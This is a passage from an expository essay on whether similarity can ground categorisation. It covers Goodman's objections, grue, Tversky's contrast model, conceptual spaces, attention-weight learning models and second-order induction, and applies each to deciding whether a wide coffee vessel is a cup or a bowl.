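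A more recent proposal, Imafuku's *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025), treats each predicate as a program that picks out a set of things, and gives shorter programs more weight. An adjustable number, which works like a temperature in physics, sets how strongly length counts. When length doesn't count, the ugly duckling theorem holds again. A preference for short descriptions would probably rule out a predicate with six "or"s. It is less likely to decide between "wide" and "for drinking", which are both short. How short a program is also depends partly on which operations the programming language has built in.

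### Whether "similar" adds anything once the respect is named

Goodman thinks that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the claim of similarity redundant rather than completing it. Motion is different in this way, because "The train is moving" is incomplete until someone says what it is moving relative to, and is then a good statement. But to say that the coffee vessel and the rice bowl are similar in both being wide is just to say that both are wide. In the same way, all written letter a's are alike in being a's, but that doesn't tell anyone how to recognise the next one.

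This is surely right for a shared property, but it works less well for comparisons of degree. On the invented width scale, the coffee vessel is at 7, the average bowl at 8 and the average cup at 3. It is natural to say that the coffee vessel is more similar in width to the average bowl than to the average cup. This can't mean that two of the vessels have the same width, since all three widths differ. Appealing to a shared range doesn't avoid the problem, because the coffee vessel and the average bowl are both between 6 and 9, but the coffee vessel and the average cup are both between 2 and 8. To explain why the first range is better evidence of similarity, one has to mention that it is narrower, which again relies on distance.

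Replacing "more similar in width" with "less different in width" only rewords the comparison. And a score that combines shape and use expresses something that neither respect expresses alone. So the redundancy claim holds for sharing a property but does not seem to hold for degrees of similarity.

Goodman anticipated this reply. He imagines someone saying that musical pitches are more alike the closer they are in vibrations per second, and asks whether middle C is more like the D next to it or the C an octave higher. Middle C is at about 262 vibrations per second, the D at 294 and the higher C at 523, so middle C is far closer in frequency to the D. Yet to many people the two Cs sound like the same note at different heights. Naming pitch as the respect therefore isn't enough, and one also has to say how to order the pitches.

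That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single quality comes with its own measure of similarity. It doesn't make comparisons of degree redundant, though, and Goodman more or less grants this when he discusses laboratory measurements. If many methods of testing people's judgments of colour or pitch produce nearly the same map, he accepts distance on that map as a standard measure of similarity for that quality under laboratory conditions. He denies only that such maps could be combined into a constant measure of how alike whole objects are, since the weights of the different qualities keep changing.

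### Green, grue and prediction

Goodman's fifth stricture concerns prediction. He answers the worry that the future may not be like the past by pointing out that, whatever happens, it will be like the past in some way. Suppose someone has measured the pressure and volume of a material several times, and the results lie on a straight line when plotted. A next result further along the line would be like the earlier ones because it lies on the same line. A result well above the line would also be like them, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier results, as one does for any possible result.

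Goodman had earlier made the same point with an invented colour word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains the example. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two hypotheses conflict about an emerald first examined in 2051, which will be blue if it is grue. (No emerald has to change colour for this to happen.) A learner who reasons that the next emerald will be like the old ones has to decide whether she means alike in being green or in being grue.

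Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words are basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is a trick, though most people think so at first. Suppose people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. To explain "green" to them, one would have to say that it means grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. The "matched" vessels worked in the same way, since "wide" was basic in one vocabulary and a clumsy compound in the other. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, likewise treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity and proved a general theorem to cover both.

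Goodman's own solution was that people are right to prefer "green" because it is better entrenched. They have used it, or words for the same things, in many past predictions, and nobody has used "grue". If two hypotheses have done equally well so far, people should prefer the one with the better entrenched words. This would probably rule out "matched" as well. But "wide" and "for drinking" are both old, familiar descriptions. Goodman calls a hypothesis "nonprojectible" when it conflicts with another, the evidence supports both, and neither has the better entrenched words. "Cups are the narrow ones" and "cups are the ones for drinking" seem to be such a pair, so by his account the learner shouldn't rely on either.

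Willard Van Orman Quine, a Harvard colleague of Goodman's, looked for the preference in the learner's biology. In a passage included in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he describes an animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle and then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine concludes that some standard of similarity must be innate. Without one, he writes in a passage quoted at the start of *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (2020), rewarding a response would tie it equally to every future episode, and nobody would learn anything.

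This seems right, and it is a serious answer to the worry that a learner faced with countless similarities could never begin. No child has to consider grue. But an innate sense that pink is close to red does little to help her compare shape with use, which she can't see in the same way. Labov's adults presumably had much the same innate sense of similarity, but still disagreed about the vessels between cups and bowls.

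Quine thought that people move beyond their innate standard of similarity. In a passage from his essay "Natural Kinds", reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection gave humans a sense of similarity that works reasonably well for simple predictions. As people grow up, this sense changes and "even turns multiple", and eventually scientific theories supply more objective standards. Where a subject has a science, these standards can help a learner a good deal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* describes the realist view that categories such as "water", "dog" and "hurricane" support good predictions because they track actual similarities in the world, unlike "round and green things".

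It is harder to see how science would settle what counts as a cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions. People make cups to drink from, so a grouping that ignored their interests would leave out much of what makes something a cup.

Even within science, there may be more than one good way to group things. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman, who preferred to talk of kinds that are relevant to some purpose. Biologists, for instance, can classify animals by form and function or by evolutionary history. Hacking adds that facts about nature may make a kind relevant, so this view doesn't turn classification into a matter of taste. Similarly, someone who needs to know whether the coffee vessel will fit on a narrow shelf has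 good reason to group it with the bowls, while someone deciding what to serve coffee in has good reason to group it with the cups. But neither purpose determines what the learner should call it, which is all she was asked.

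## Specifying the respects: feature lists, quality dimensions and the act of comparing

A learner can use a purpose to decide which respects to compare. But people often say that one thing is like another without mentioning a purpose or a respect, and others mostly understand them. Psychologists and cognitive scientists have proposed several accounts of how this works, and some make "similar in some respect" exact enough to calculate with.

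### Lists of features

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described each thing by a list of features, such as "wide" or "for drinking". He then calculated how similar a is to b like this:

s(a, b) = θ × f(A ∩ B) − α × f(A − B) − β × f(B − A)

A and B are the feature lists of a and b. A ∩ B contains the features on both lists, A − B those only on a's list, and B − A those only on b's. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the non-negative weights θ, α and β set how much each of the three sets counts. Tversky called this the contrast model.

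He derived it from five assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. One is that only these three sets matter. Another is that things become more alike when they gain a shared feature or lose an unshared one. If the features of block letters are their strokes, for example, E is more like F than like I.

The model allows a to be more like b than b is like a. Tversky expected this because someone who judges how similar a is to b focuses on a, so a's own peculiarities count more heavily against the match (α is greater than β). Suppose the learner lists these features:

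- coffee vessel: for drinking, found in cafés, wide
- teacup: for drinking, found in cafés, narrow, has a handle, has a saucer
- rice bowl: for eating, comes with chopsticks, wide

Let every feature add 1 to f, and let θ = 1, α = 2 and β = ½.

| Comparison | Shared features | Only the first thing's | Only the second thing's | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee vessel to teacup | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
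| Teacup to coffee vessel | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 − 6 − 0.5 = −4.5 |
| Coffee vessel to rice bowl | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 − 4 − 1 = −4 |
| Rice bowl to coffee vessel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 − 4 − 1 = −4 |

The zero point is arbitrary, so only the order of the scores matters. The coffee vessel is more like the teacup than the teacup is like the coffee vessel, because the teacup has the longer list. With these numbers, the direction of the comparison also changes which object counts as more similar to the coffee vessel. The coffee vessel is more like the teacup than it is like the rice bowl (−1.5 against −4), but the rice bowl is more like the coffee vessel than the teacup is (−4 against −4.5).

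The result also depends on which features she lists. If she adds "has no handle" to the lists for the coffee vessel and the rice bowl, the coffee vessel scores −3.5 with the teacup and −3 with the rice bowl, so it is now more like the bowl in the first direction too. Tversky acknowledged that people know far more about a thing than they use in a comparison. He wrote that the short list of relevant features, which the contrast model takes as its starting point, comes from "a prior process of extraction and compilation".

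People can produce such lists. Tversky gave 40 students 70 seconds per vehicle to write down the features of twelve vehicles, including a bus, a raft and a sled. A different group rated how similar the vehicles were. The numbers of shared and unshared features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72, which rose to 0.87 when he accounted for how many students had mentioned each feature. This is a good result for familiar things, but it doesn't show that people would agree on a list for something new to them.

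### How the question and the alternatives change the answer

To test whether similarity has a direction, Tversky chose 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. He asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 of them chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of every pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in each pair reversed for the second group. Ratings were reliably higher on average when people judged how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one. The distance formula from earlier can't produce this result, because the distance from x to y is the same as the distance from y to x.

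The effect goes beyond how people like to phrase things. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up, one after the other, and said whether they were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% when the standard was part of the other letter.

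People's comparisons also depend on whether they are asked about similarity or difference. In one group of students, 67% said that West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal. In another group, 70% said that the two Germanies were more *different* than Ceylon and Nepal. The students knew the Germanies better, so they could think of more features for them, both shared and unshared. The contrast model can explain the results if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

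Tversky also thought that the alternatives change which features are salient. He asked 35 students whether Austria was most similar to Sweden, Poland or Hungary. Sweden got 49% of the choices, Hungary 36% and Poland 15%. For another 35 students, he replaced Poland with Norway, and Hungary got 60%, Norway 26% and Sweden 14%. He proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. Presumably communism separated them in the first case and geography in the second.

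These numbers are less impressive than they look, because most of Sweden's fall could be due to students choosing Norway instead. A student who thought Austria resembled Scandinavia had one Scandinavian country to choose in the first list and two in the second. Sweden and Norway together got 40% in the second group, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the first, a difference of about three students.

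Tversky's test of the extension effect avoids this problem because people rated the similarity of pairs instead of choosing between countries. The countries in each pair were neighbours, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Some groups rated eight European pairs or eight American pairs, while others rated four of each. The same pairs got higher ratings on average in the mixed sets. On Tversky's account, people ignore the fact that two countries are both European when every country on the list is, but count it as a similarity once American countries appear. The statistical evidence was borderline (t = 2.11 across 16 pairs).

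If Tversky is right, people group things by similarity, but the grouping also affects how similar the things seem. This makes it harder to classify the coffee vessel by similarity. Its use for drinking might stand out among plates and soup dishes, and its width might stand out among mugs and tall glasses.

### A space for each respect

Features suit countries better than colours or sounds, which vary continuously. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) treats a respect as a dimension, or a small group of dimensions, with its own geometry. Weight is a line that starts at zero, while colour needs three dimensions, one of which is a circle of hues. The closer two things are in a respect's space, the more similar they are in that respect.

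This helps with Goodman's puzzle about whether middle C is more like the next D or the C an octave up. A natural tone contains higher frequencies, called harmonics, as well as its basic frequency. Gärdenfors points out that a tone shares more harmonics with its octave than with any other tone, so the two sound alike even though their basic frequencies are far apart. A good map of pitch has to include this similarity as well as the line from low to high. These two kinds of closeness explain why both answers are tempting, but they don't settle how to weigh one against the other.

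An object has a place in several spaces at once. Hernández Conde explains in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that the kind of concept a noun expresses consists of regions in several spaces, a weight for how much each space matters, and information about how the regions are correlated. A change of context can switch a space off or change its weight, which amounts to stretching or shrinking the space.

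On the invented scores for width and use for drinking, the coffee vessel differs from the average cup by 4 points in width and 0 in use, and from the average bowl by 1 point in width and 5 in use. If width has weight w and use has weight 1 − w, the distances are 4w and 5 − 4w. The vessel is closer to the average cup when w is below 0.625 and closer to the average bowl when w is above it. Someone arranging a shelf might well give width more weight than that, and someone making breakfast might well give it less.

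Gärdenfors also requires natural concepts to be convex regions, which means that if two things fall under a concept, so does everything between them. The prototype model meets this requirement automatically, because assigning every point to the closest prototype divides a space into convex cells. "Grue" isn't convex in the ordinary space, so the requirement rules it out if the ordinary space is the right one to use. The requirement doesn't help with the coffee vessel, because the wide things and the things for drinking both form convex regions.

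The theory must also explain where the dimensions come from. Gärdenfors thinks that some are innate and that people learn others (young children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass). Still others come from a culture or from science, which introduced the distinction between weight and mass. He says the main obstacle to applying the theory is that we don't know the relevant dimensions.

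An object's use illustrates the difficulty. Gärdenfors, in *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces*, suggests analysing an artefact's function by the actions it makes possible, with each action described as a pattern of forces. A score from 0 to 10 for drinking is a crude substitute for that. But the two vessels make much the same actions possible, since people could eat cereal from the coffee vessel and do drink the leftover milk from a cereal bowl. Their uses differ mostly in what people actually do with them, which someone would have to add as a further respect.

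### Respects that emerge during the comparison

Tversky's model needs a list of features before the comparison starts, and Gärdenfors's needs a set of dimensions. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argue that people work out some of the respects while comparing.

In their first experiment, 24 students looked at pairs of drawings and typed the similarities and differences within each pair. Some of the drawings were ambiguous. One had either three prongs or four, depending on whether the bump at the end counted as a prong or as part of the base. Some students saw it beside a figure with three clear prongs, and others beside a figure with four. They tended to describe it as having the same number of prongs as its partner. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the reading that matched its partner, and 4.86 fitted the other reading.

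This happened even when the students listed differences. When the ambiguous drawing was paired with the four-pronged figure, for instance, they often wrote that it had a warped prong, which assumes that the bump is a prong. With unambiguous drawings, the students mostly mentioned features that the partner lacked, so people don't simply make everything match. But when a drawing has no definite number of prongs, nobody can put the right number on its feature list before the comparison.

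In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. When "sunrise" appeared with only one other word, they rated it 4.6 for similarity to "sunset" and 5.2 for similarity to "sunbeam". When they saw all three words together, the ratings were 6.4 and 5.7, so "sunset" became the more similar word. Medin and colleagues think that the contrast between two opposites stands out when the pair appears alone, and that a third word makes it easier to notice what the opposites share. The order reversed in only two of the eight sets of opposites, but the ratings shifted in that direction in seven.

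The same researchers also found evidence against the simple version of the contrast model used above, in which each feature adds a fixed amount. They showed people groups of shapes. Two groups could match in their parts (both contain a triangle) or in how the parts are related (both contain two figures of the same shape). An extra match of either kind made more difference when there were already many of that kind, so the value of a match depends on the other matches.

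Goodman had presented similarity as hopelessly changeable. Medin and colleagues prefer to compare it to "two yoked chameleons", since each of the two things limits how people can interpret the other. The order of a pair can matter as well. People more often mentioned that both animals live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. (The instructions did tell them to consider the second animal first, which probably strengthened the effect.)

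### Whether the models answer Goodman

Some philosophers have concluded that Tversky's and Gärdenfors's models defeat Goodman's dismissal of similarity. They accept that similarity depends on context, as the luggage example suggests, but deny that this makes it useless. In their view, each context has its own precise similarity function. The argument from counting shared properties doesn't affect these functions, because it counts every class of things as a property, whereas a context admits only some properties.

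These philosophers also argue that similarity isn't redundant. On Gärdenfors's account, closeness to typical examples determines where red stops and orange begins. Two shades on either side of that line can be almost identical, though one is red and the other orange, so their similarity can't consist in both being red or both being orange.

Medin and colleagues add that "similar" is useful partly because it leaves the respects unspecified. Someone who hears that quaggas are similar to zebras can guess, without being told, that quaggas have hooves. Medin and colleagues offer this as an intuition, without data, but it seems plausible.

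This is a good reply to the charge that similarity has no place in science, because the experiments show that similarity changes in ways researchers can often predict. It is a much weaker defence of overall similarity, since a family of similarity functions, one for each context, includes none for things considered apart from any context. Goodman could accept all these models and still ask how people choose the context.

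### Who supplies the context

The choice of respects is easy when somebody states the context. Medin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when he told them to think about pets. In other cases the task makes the context clear. A program that forms the past tense of new verbs should compare them with known verbs by sound, whereas a model of how one word brings another to mind also needs to compare meanings.

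The coffee vessel's contents are one possible source of context. According to *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle, the people Labov tested were inclined to call a vessel a bowl if it had food in it. By the same reasoning, coffee should make the learner's vessel a cup, but the French put coffee in it every morning and call it a bowl.

A request for a name may also act as a context. In an experiment that Medin and colleagues describe, an adult showed young children an object and asked them to find another one. When the adult called the object a "wug" and asked for another wug, the children relied more on shape and less on size or texture. For the learner, this would favour "bowl". But in a study of infants aged 10 to 12 months, some had experienced how the bottom of a cup holds things in. These infants extended the idea of a container by that function,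 while those without the experience went by overall resemblance. A learner who thinks about what cups are for might likewise favour "cup".

Psychologists could probably find out which of these influences is strongest for most people, but Tversky's predictions show the limits of that approach. He could predict which way the choices about Austria would shift because he had first asked other students to sort the same countries into pairs. By the same method, he could predict how people would classify the coffee vessel only by asking people whether they group it with the cups or the bowls, which is the question the learner wanted to use similarity to answer.

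She might instead ask what context her teacher had in mind. But comparing by shape and comparing by use give all six vessels the same names, so the teacher did not need to choose between them. If the teacher had never thought of a wide vessel for drinking, there may be no fact about which comparison the lesson relied on.

Medin and colleagues concede that if goals and theories determine which similarities count, then the explanation lies in the goals and theories rather than in similarity. The learner's only goal is to use the word correctly, and that goal can't guide her until she knows which use is correct.

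## Setting the weights: learning from the examples which respects matter

The learner knows what each of her six vessels is called, as well as its shape and use, and she can use the names to work out which respects to compare. If cups and bowls both come in white and blue, colour doesn't help her tell them apart, so she can stop comparing it. This is the most direct answer to Goodman, because although the importance of a respect may well change from one task to the next, the labels in each task are evidence about which respects matter for it.

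The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Second-Order Induction*, distinguish two steps. In first-order induction, someone predicts a new case from similar past cases. In second-order induction, she learns from the past cases what should count as similar. Their example is judging the quality of a car. A child may judge by colour, while an adult, who has seen good and bad cars of the same colour, judges by make.

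### How people shift their attention

Nosofsky (1986), in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, tested whether people change their weights in this way. The stimuli were sixteen semicircles in four sizes, each with a line running from the centre to the edge at one of four angles. Two people took part over many sessions.

In the identification task, each person learned a different response for each of the sixteen figures. People confuse figures that look alike to them, so Nosofsky could use their mistakes to map how far apart the figures were in size and angle. The same two people then learned four different ways of sorting the figures into two categories. A single dimension was enough for one of these, but the other three required both.

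The map from the first task accurately predicted how people sorted the figures only when Nosofsky let the weights in the generalized context model differ between tasks. This suggests that similarity is not fixed. Most of the fitted weight moved to one dimension when that dimension separated the categories, and the weights were more even when both dimensions were needed. The fitted weights were roughly those that would have led to the fewest mistakes.

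Two people is a very small sample, although each gave enough answers for Nosofsky to analyse them separately. The figures also differed in only two obvious ways, so the participants had to weigh these differences but didn't have to find them.

The generalized context model has weights but no account of how people arrive at them. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, supplied one. ALCOVE is a small neural network that stores every training example and calculates similarity as the generalized context model does, with an adjustable attention strength for each dimension. It also has an adjustable link between each example and each category. After every guess, the program compares its output with the right answer and squares the errors. It then changes each attention strength a little:

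change in attention to a dimension = −(learning rate) × (slope of the error as that attention increases)

If more attention to width would reduce the error, the slope is negative and attention to width goes up. The links change by the same method, called gradient descent.

Kruschke's illustration has four examples at the corners of a square. If the two on the left belong to one category and the two on the right to the other, attention to the horizontal dimension rises and attention to the vertical one falls. The members of each category then become more similar to each other and less similar to those in the other. People find the task harder when diagonally opposite corners belong to the same category, because neither dimension alone separates the categories.

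ALCOVE can stretch the square sideways or upwards, but not diagonally. Kruschke counts this in its favour, because people also tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary. But this limit also means that the labels only help to divide attention among dimensions somebody has already supplied. A version of ALCOVE that compares vessels by width and use can't shift attention to whether they are "matched", because that isn't one of its dimensions.

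### Whether learning a category changes how similar things seem

Nosofsky's weights could describe how people decide without describing how similar things seem to them. To find out whether learning a category changes perceived similarity, psychologists have compared similarity ratings from people who have learned the category with ratings from people who haven't.

Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, found that people who had learned a category rated its members as more alike than a control group did. This happened with stimuli that varied in two dimensions and with pictures of real objects, but not with stimuli that varied in only one dimension. Members of different categories did not come to seem less alike. Earlier studies had found that members of the same category came to seem more alike, that members of different categories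 came to seem less alike, or both.

The difficulty of the categories may explain some of this variation. Pothos and Reppa (2014), in *The fickle nature of similarity change as a result of categorization*, recruited 219 students to rate the similarity of arrow-like shapes that varied in length and head width. Some of the students first learned to sort the shapes into two categories. When the categories were far apart, learning them made no reliable difference to the ratings. When they were close together or had a more complicated boundary, learning raised the similarity ratings for members of the same category but didn't reliably change the ratings for shapes in different categories. Pothos and Reppa point out that new attention weights alone are unlikely to produce this pattern, because changing the weight of a dimension changes distances everywhere along it, between categories as well as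 within them.

People might also rate two things as more similar simply because they have learned the same name for both. Goldstone, Lippa and Shiffrin (2001), in *Altering object representations through category learning*, tested this by asking people to compare the labelled objects with a neutral object outside the categories. If the ratings of two objects with the same label become more alike when each is compared with the neutral one, the shared label can't be the direct reason, because the neutral object doesn't have it. They found both a bias from labels, which mostly affected pairs from different categories, and a change in how people represented the objects, which mostly affected pairs from the same category.

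So there is fairly good evidence that learning labels can change similarity, but labels don't fully control it. In Livingston, Andrews and Dwyer's *Ties That Bind*, people learned names for two groups of fish, and then learned to give some fish in between the name of the group that was further away. On a map of their similarity ratings, these fish still moved towards the nearer group. The same paper describes a study by Malt and colleagues in which speakers of Chinese, English and Spanish named sixty containers. The Chinese speakers used five words, the English seven and the Spanish fifteen, and the boundaries between the words fell in different places. Yet the three groups sorted the containers by overall similarity in much the same way.

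This is awkward for the idea that people learn from names how similar things are overall. It is less of a problem for the idea that they learn which respects to use when naming, since someone could give width a lot of weight when naming a container and much less when judging how similar it is to other containers.

### The coffee vessel with different weights

With the invented scores for width and use, c = 1, and both weights set to one half, the coffee vessel was slightly more likely to be a bowl under the exemplar model. Here is the same calculation with two other sets of weights.

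| Stored vessel | Difference in width, in use | Distance (width 0.8, use 0.2) | Similarity | Distance (width 0.2, use 0.8) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup (2, 9) | 5, 0 | 4.0 | 0.0183 | 1.0 | 0.3679 |
| Cup (3, 8) | 4, 1 | 3.4 | 0.0334 | 1.6 | 0.2019 |
| Cup (4, 10) | 3, 1 | 2.6 | 0.0743 | 1.4 | 0.2466 |
| Bowl (8, 2) | 1, 7 | 2.2 | 0.1108 | 5.8 | 0.0030 |
| Bowl (9, 3) | 2, 6 | 2.8 | 0.0608 | 5.2 | 0.0055 |
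| Bowl (7, 7) | 0, 2 | 0.4 | 0.6703 | 1.6 | 0.2019 |

With most of the weight on width, the similarities to the cups add up to 0.126 and those to the bowls to 0.842. The probability of "cup" is 0.126 ÷ 0.968, or about 0.13. With the weights reversed, the sums are 0.816 and 0.210, and the probability is 0.816 ÷ 1.027, or about 0.80.

She can use the six names to compare weights. Argenziano and Gilboa hide each known case in turn, as she did when choosing a rule, but they average the squared errors. For the vessels, the error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right name.

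| Weight on width | Probability of "bowl" for the hidden cereal bowl | Average squared error over all six | Probability of "cup" for the coffee vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.069 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The names clearly depend more on width, so by this method the coffee vessel is a bowl. This is a success for the direct answer to Goodman, because nobody had to tell her that width mattered more.

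Nearly all of the difference comes from the cereal bowl. It is the only one of the six vessels that is wide and also scores fairly high for drinking, and its name is "bowl". That drinking score comes from the leftover milk. If she had given it a 2 because people mostly eat from it, the model would give every hidden vessel its right name with a probability above 0.9, whether the weight on width was 0.8 or 0.2. The coffee vessel would still probably be a bowl at a weight of 0.8 (0.23 for "cup") and almost certainly a cup at 0.2 (0.99). So the evidence for width depends on how she scored one bowl before she started to learn the weights.

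### Respects that always went together

With the yes-or-no descriptions she started from, every setting of the weights sorted the known vessels perfectly. The same problem arises with numerical scores if any two learned vessels differ by the same amount in width as they do in use. Call that amount d. If the weight on width is w, the distance between them is

w × d + (1 − w) × d = d

and w has dropped out. Every weight gives the same distances between the learned vessels, the same predictions for the hidden ones and the same errors. For the coffee vessel the two differences are not the same, so w matters again.

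A thousand more narrow cups for drinking and wide bowls for eating wouldn't change this. Nor would training ALCOVE for longer. When the two differences are always equal, the error has the same slope for both attention strengths, so each gets the same change at every step, and any gap between them at the start remains. If ALCOVE starts with more attention on width, it still has more on width when training ends. In other words, its verdict on the coffee vessel would depend on a preference that it didn't get from the examples. (Neural networks that learn from photographs have preferences of this kind too.)

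Argenziano and Gilboa describe the same situation. If two variables match in every past case, and each extra variable counts slightly against a similarity function because people have to observe and remember it, the best function never uses both. One person may use the first variable and another the second. They will agree about every new case in which the variables still match, without noticing that their reasons differ, but may disagree when the variables no longer match.

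A case that separates shape from use can help. If the learner found out that a narrow vessel for eating is called a bowl, she could conclude that use outweighs shape, which would make the coffee vessel a cup. But this assumes that the same two weights apply to both kinds of vessel. The rule "cup only if it is narrow and for drinking" also fits the new example, but it makes the coffee vessel a bowl. To settle the matter without that assumption, she would need to learn what a wide vessel for drinking is called, and then she would no longer be inferring the name from resemblance.

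Even cases that separate the respects may not favour either one. Argenziano and Gilboa give an example with twelve cases and two yes-or-no variables. In eight cases the variables agree and the outcome matches them. In the other four they disagree, and the outcome matches the first variable twice and the second twice. Using either variable alone gives an average squared error of 0.2, while using both gives 0.33. For a new case with a "yes" on the first variable and a "no" on the second, someone who uses only the first puts the probability of a "yes" outcome at five sixths, and someone who uses only the second puts it at one sixth.

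### When the cases single out one similarity function

Exact ties like this one might be rare. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, prove more general results about when people with the same data can expect to agree.

The results are encouraging when the number of variables is fixed and the number of cases grows. Suppose the outcome depends only on those variables and changes smoothly with them, and every combination of values can occur. With enough cases, all the nearly best similarity functions will very probably use exactly the variables that matter, and their predictions will be close. Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of predicting when water boils. Experimenters can vary the temperature and pressure as often as they like, and they soon learn that it doesn't matter who holds the thermometer.

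The assumption that every combination can occur rules out respects that always go together. People can reach this agreement with quite different weights, as long as all the weights are large. Large weights have the same effect as a high sensitivity, so each prediction depends on past cases that are almost identical to the new one in every respect that matters, and how the weight is divided among the respects hardly makes a difference. This is reassuring for an ordinary teacup when the learner has already seen many, but it doesn't help with a vessel unlike any the learner has seen.

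Discouragingly, when there are many variables and relatively few cases, as when historians try to predict revolutions, very different sets of variables will probably fit the past about equally well. For example, suppose she also records 200 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each of the six vessels, such as whether it was bought on a weekday, and that each fact is as random as a coin toss. The chance that a given fact is the same for all three cups and the opposite for all three bowls is 2 in 64, so she should expect about six of the 200 to separate the cups from the bowls perfectly, just as shape does.

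Argenziano and Gilboa also prove that finding the best set of variables is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem of this kind. Two people could end up with different weights even if the data favoured one set, because at least one of them failed to find it. Trying every set is easy with two respects, which give only four sets, but impractical with 100, which give 2¹⁰⁰. The proof depends on the fixed penalty for each extra variable, and they say the result may not hold without it.

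Someone who has grown up among cups and bowls can learn much more about the weights than the learner with six examples. She has seen many vessels whose shape and use don't go together in the usual way, such as soup mugs, wide teacups and small deep bowls, and can learn from what people call them. But the encouraging result assumes that the outcome is the same whenever the relevant variables are the same. Labov's adults had all that experience and still gave different names to the same drawing. If speakers differ in this way about vessels like hers, they aren't following a single rule based on shape and use. More examples from more speakers would then teach her how often people say "cup", but wouldn't give her one correct set of weights.

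## Checking whether resemblance is the right basis for the verdict

So far the learner has assumed that once she has settled which respects count and how much, the coffee vessel belongs with whichever vessels it resembles more. But several experiments suggest that people sometimes put a thing in one category while judging it more similar to another.

### A disc between a quarter and a pizza

In 1989 the American psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, halfway between their size estimates for a quarter, the American 25-cent coin (one inch), and the smallest pizza (five inches). One group decided whether the object was a quarter or a pizza, and a separate group decided which it was more similar to. Rips used other pairs too, each with one category that was fixed in some way and one that varied. Thibaut and Dupont report in *Dissociation between Categorization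 and Similarity Judgments* that 63% of the first group chose the variable category, such as pizza, while 69% of the second group found the object more similar to the fixed one, such as quarters.

The similarity answers make sense because every quarter is two inches smaller than the object, whereas only the smallest pizzas come within two inches of it. But the law fixes a quarter's diameter, while a cook can make a three-inch pizza. Rips concluded that people classify by this sort of knowledge and not by similarity.

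However, more than a third of the first group chose the fixed category, which they should have ruled out according to Rips's explanation. People also had to pick one of the two names, even though "neither" would have been a sensible answer.

Edward Smith and Steven Sloman tried to repeat the result in 1994 and found it fragile. In their first experiment, the two judgments did not differ. Rips had asked people to think aloud, so Smith and Sloman did the same in a second experiment. This time 67% put the object in the variable category, and the similarity choices divided evenly. The difference between the two judgments was reliable, but there was no longer a majority who found the object more similar to the fixed category.

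The split disappeared again when Smith and Sloman added a typical detail, such as the round object's silver colour. With that detail, 77% put the object in the fixed category and 74% found it more similar to that category. A silver colour doesn't make a three-inch coin legal, so anyone applying a strict rule about size should have ignored it. But people may have found a silver pizza even less plausible than an oversized coin.

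Thibaut and Dupont avoided such complications by teaching 22 students to sort unfamiliar shapes. Each shape stood on four legs, grouped as one and three in the first category and as two and two in the second. The tops of the shapes were much more conspicuous. Many shapes in the first category had a mushroom-like top, and many in the second had an angular one. The remaining tops appeared in both categories, so students could sort every shape correctly only by looking at the legs.

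The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the typical top of the other. Of the 11 students who had seen no mixed shapes in training, 10 classified nearly all the new shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the matching top. The other 11 had seen one mixed shape in each category during training, and only two of them answered in this way. Most of the rest seem to have used the legs for both judgments.

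This is better evidence than the disc, because the same people gave both answers and knew nothing about the shapes beyond what they had seen. But it doesn't show that classification works without similarity. Thibaut and Dupont think people use the same process for both judgments but sometimes apply it to different features. That fits the training, which gave the students feedback on how they sorted each shape but none on their similarity judgments.

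### Animals that change their appearance

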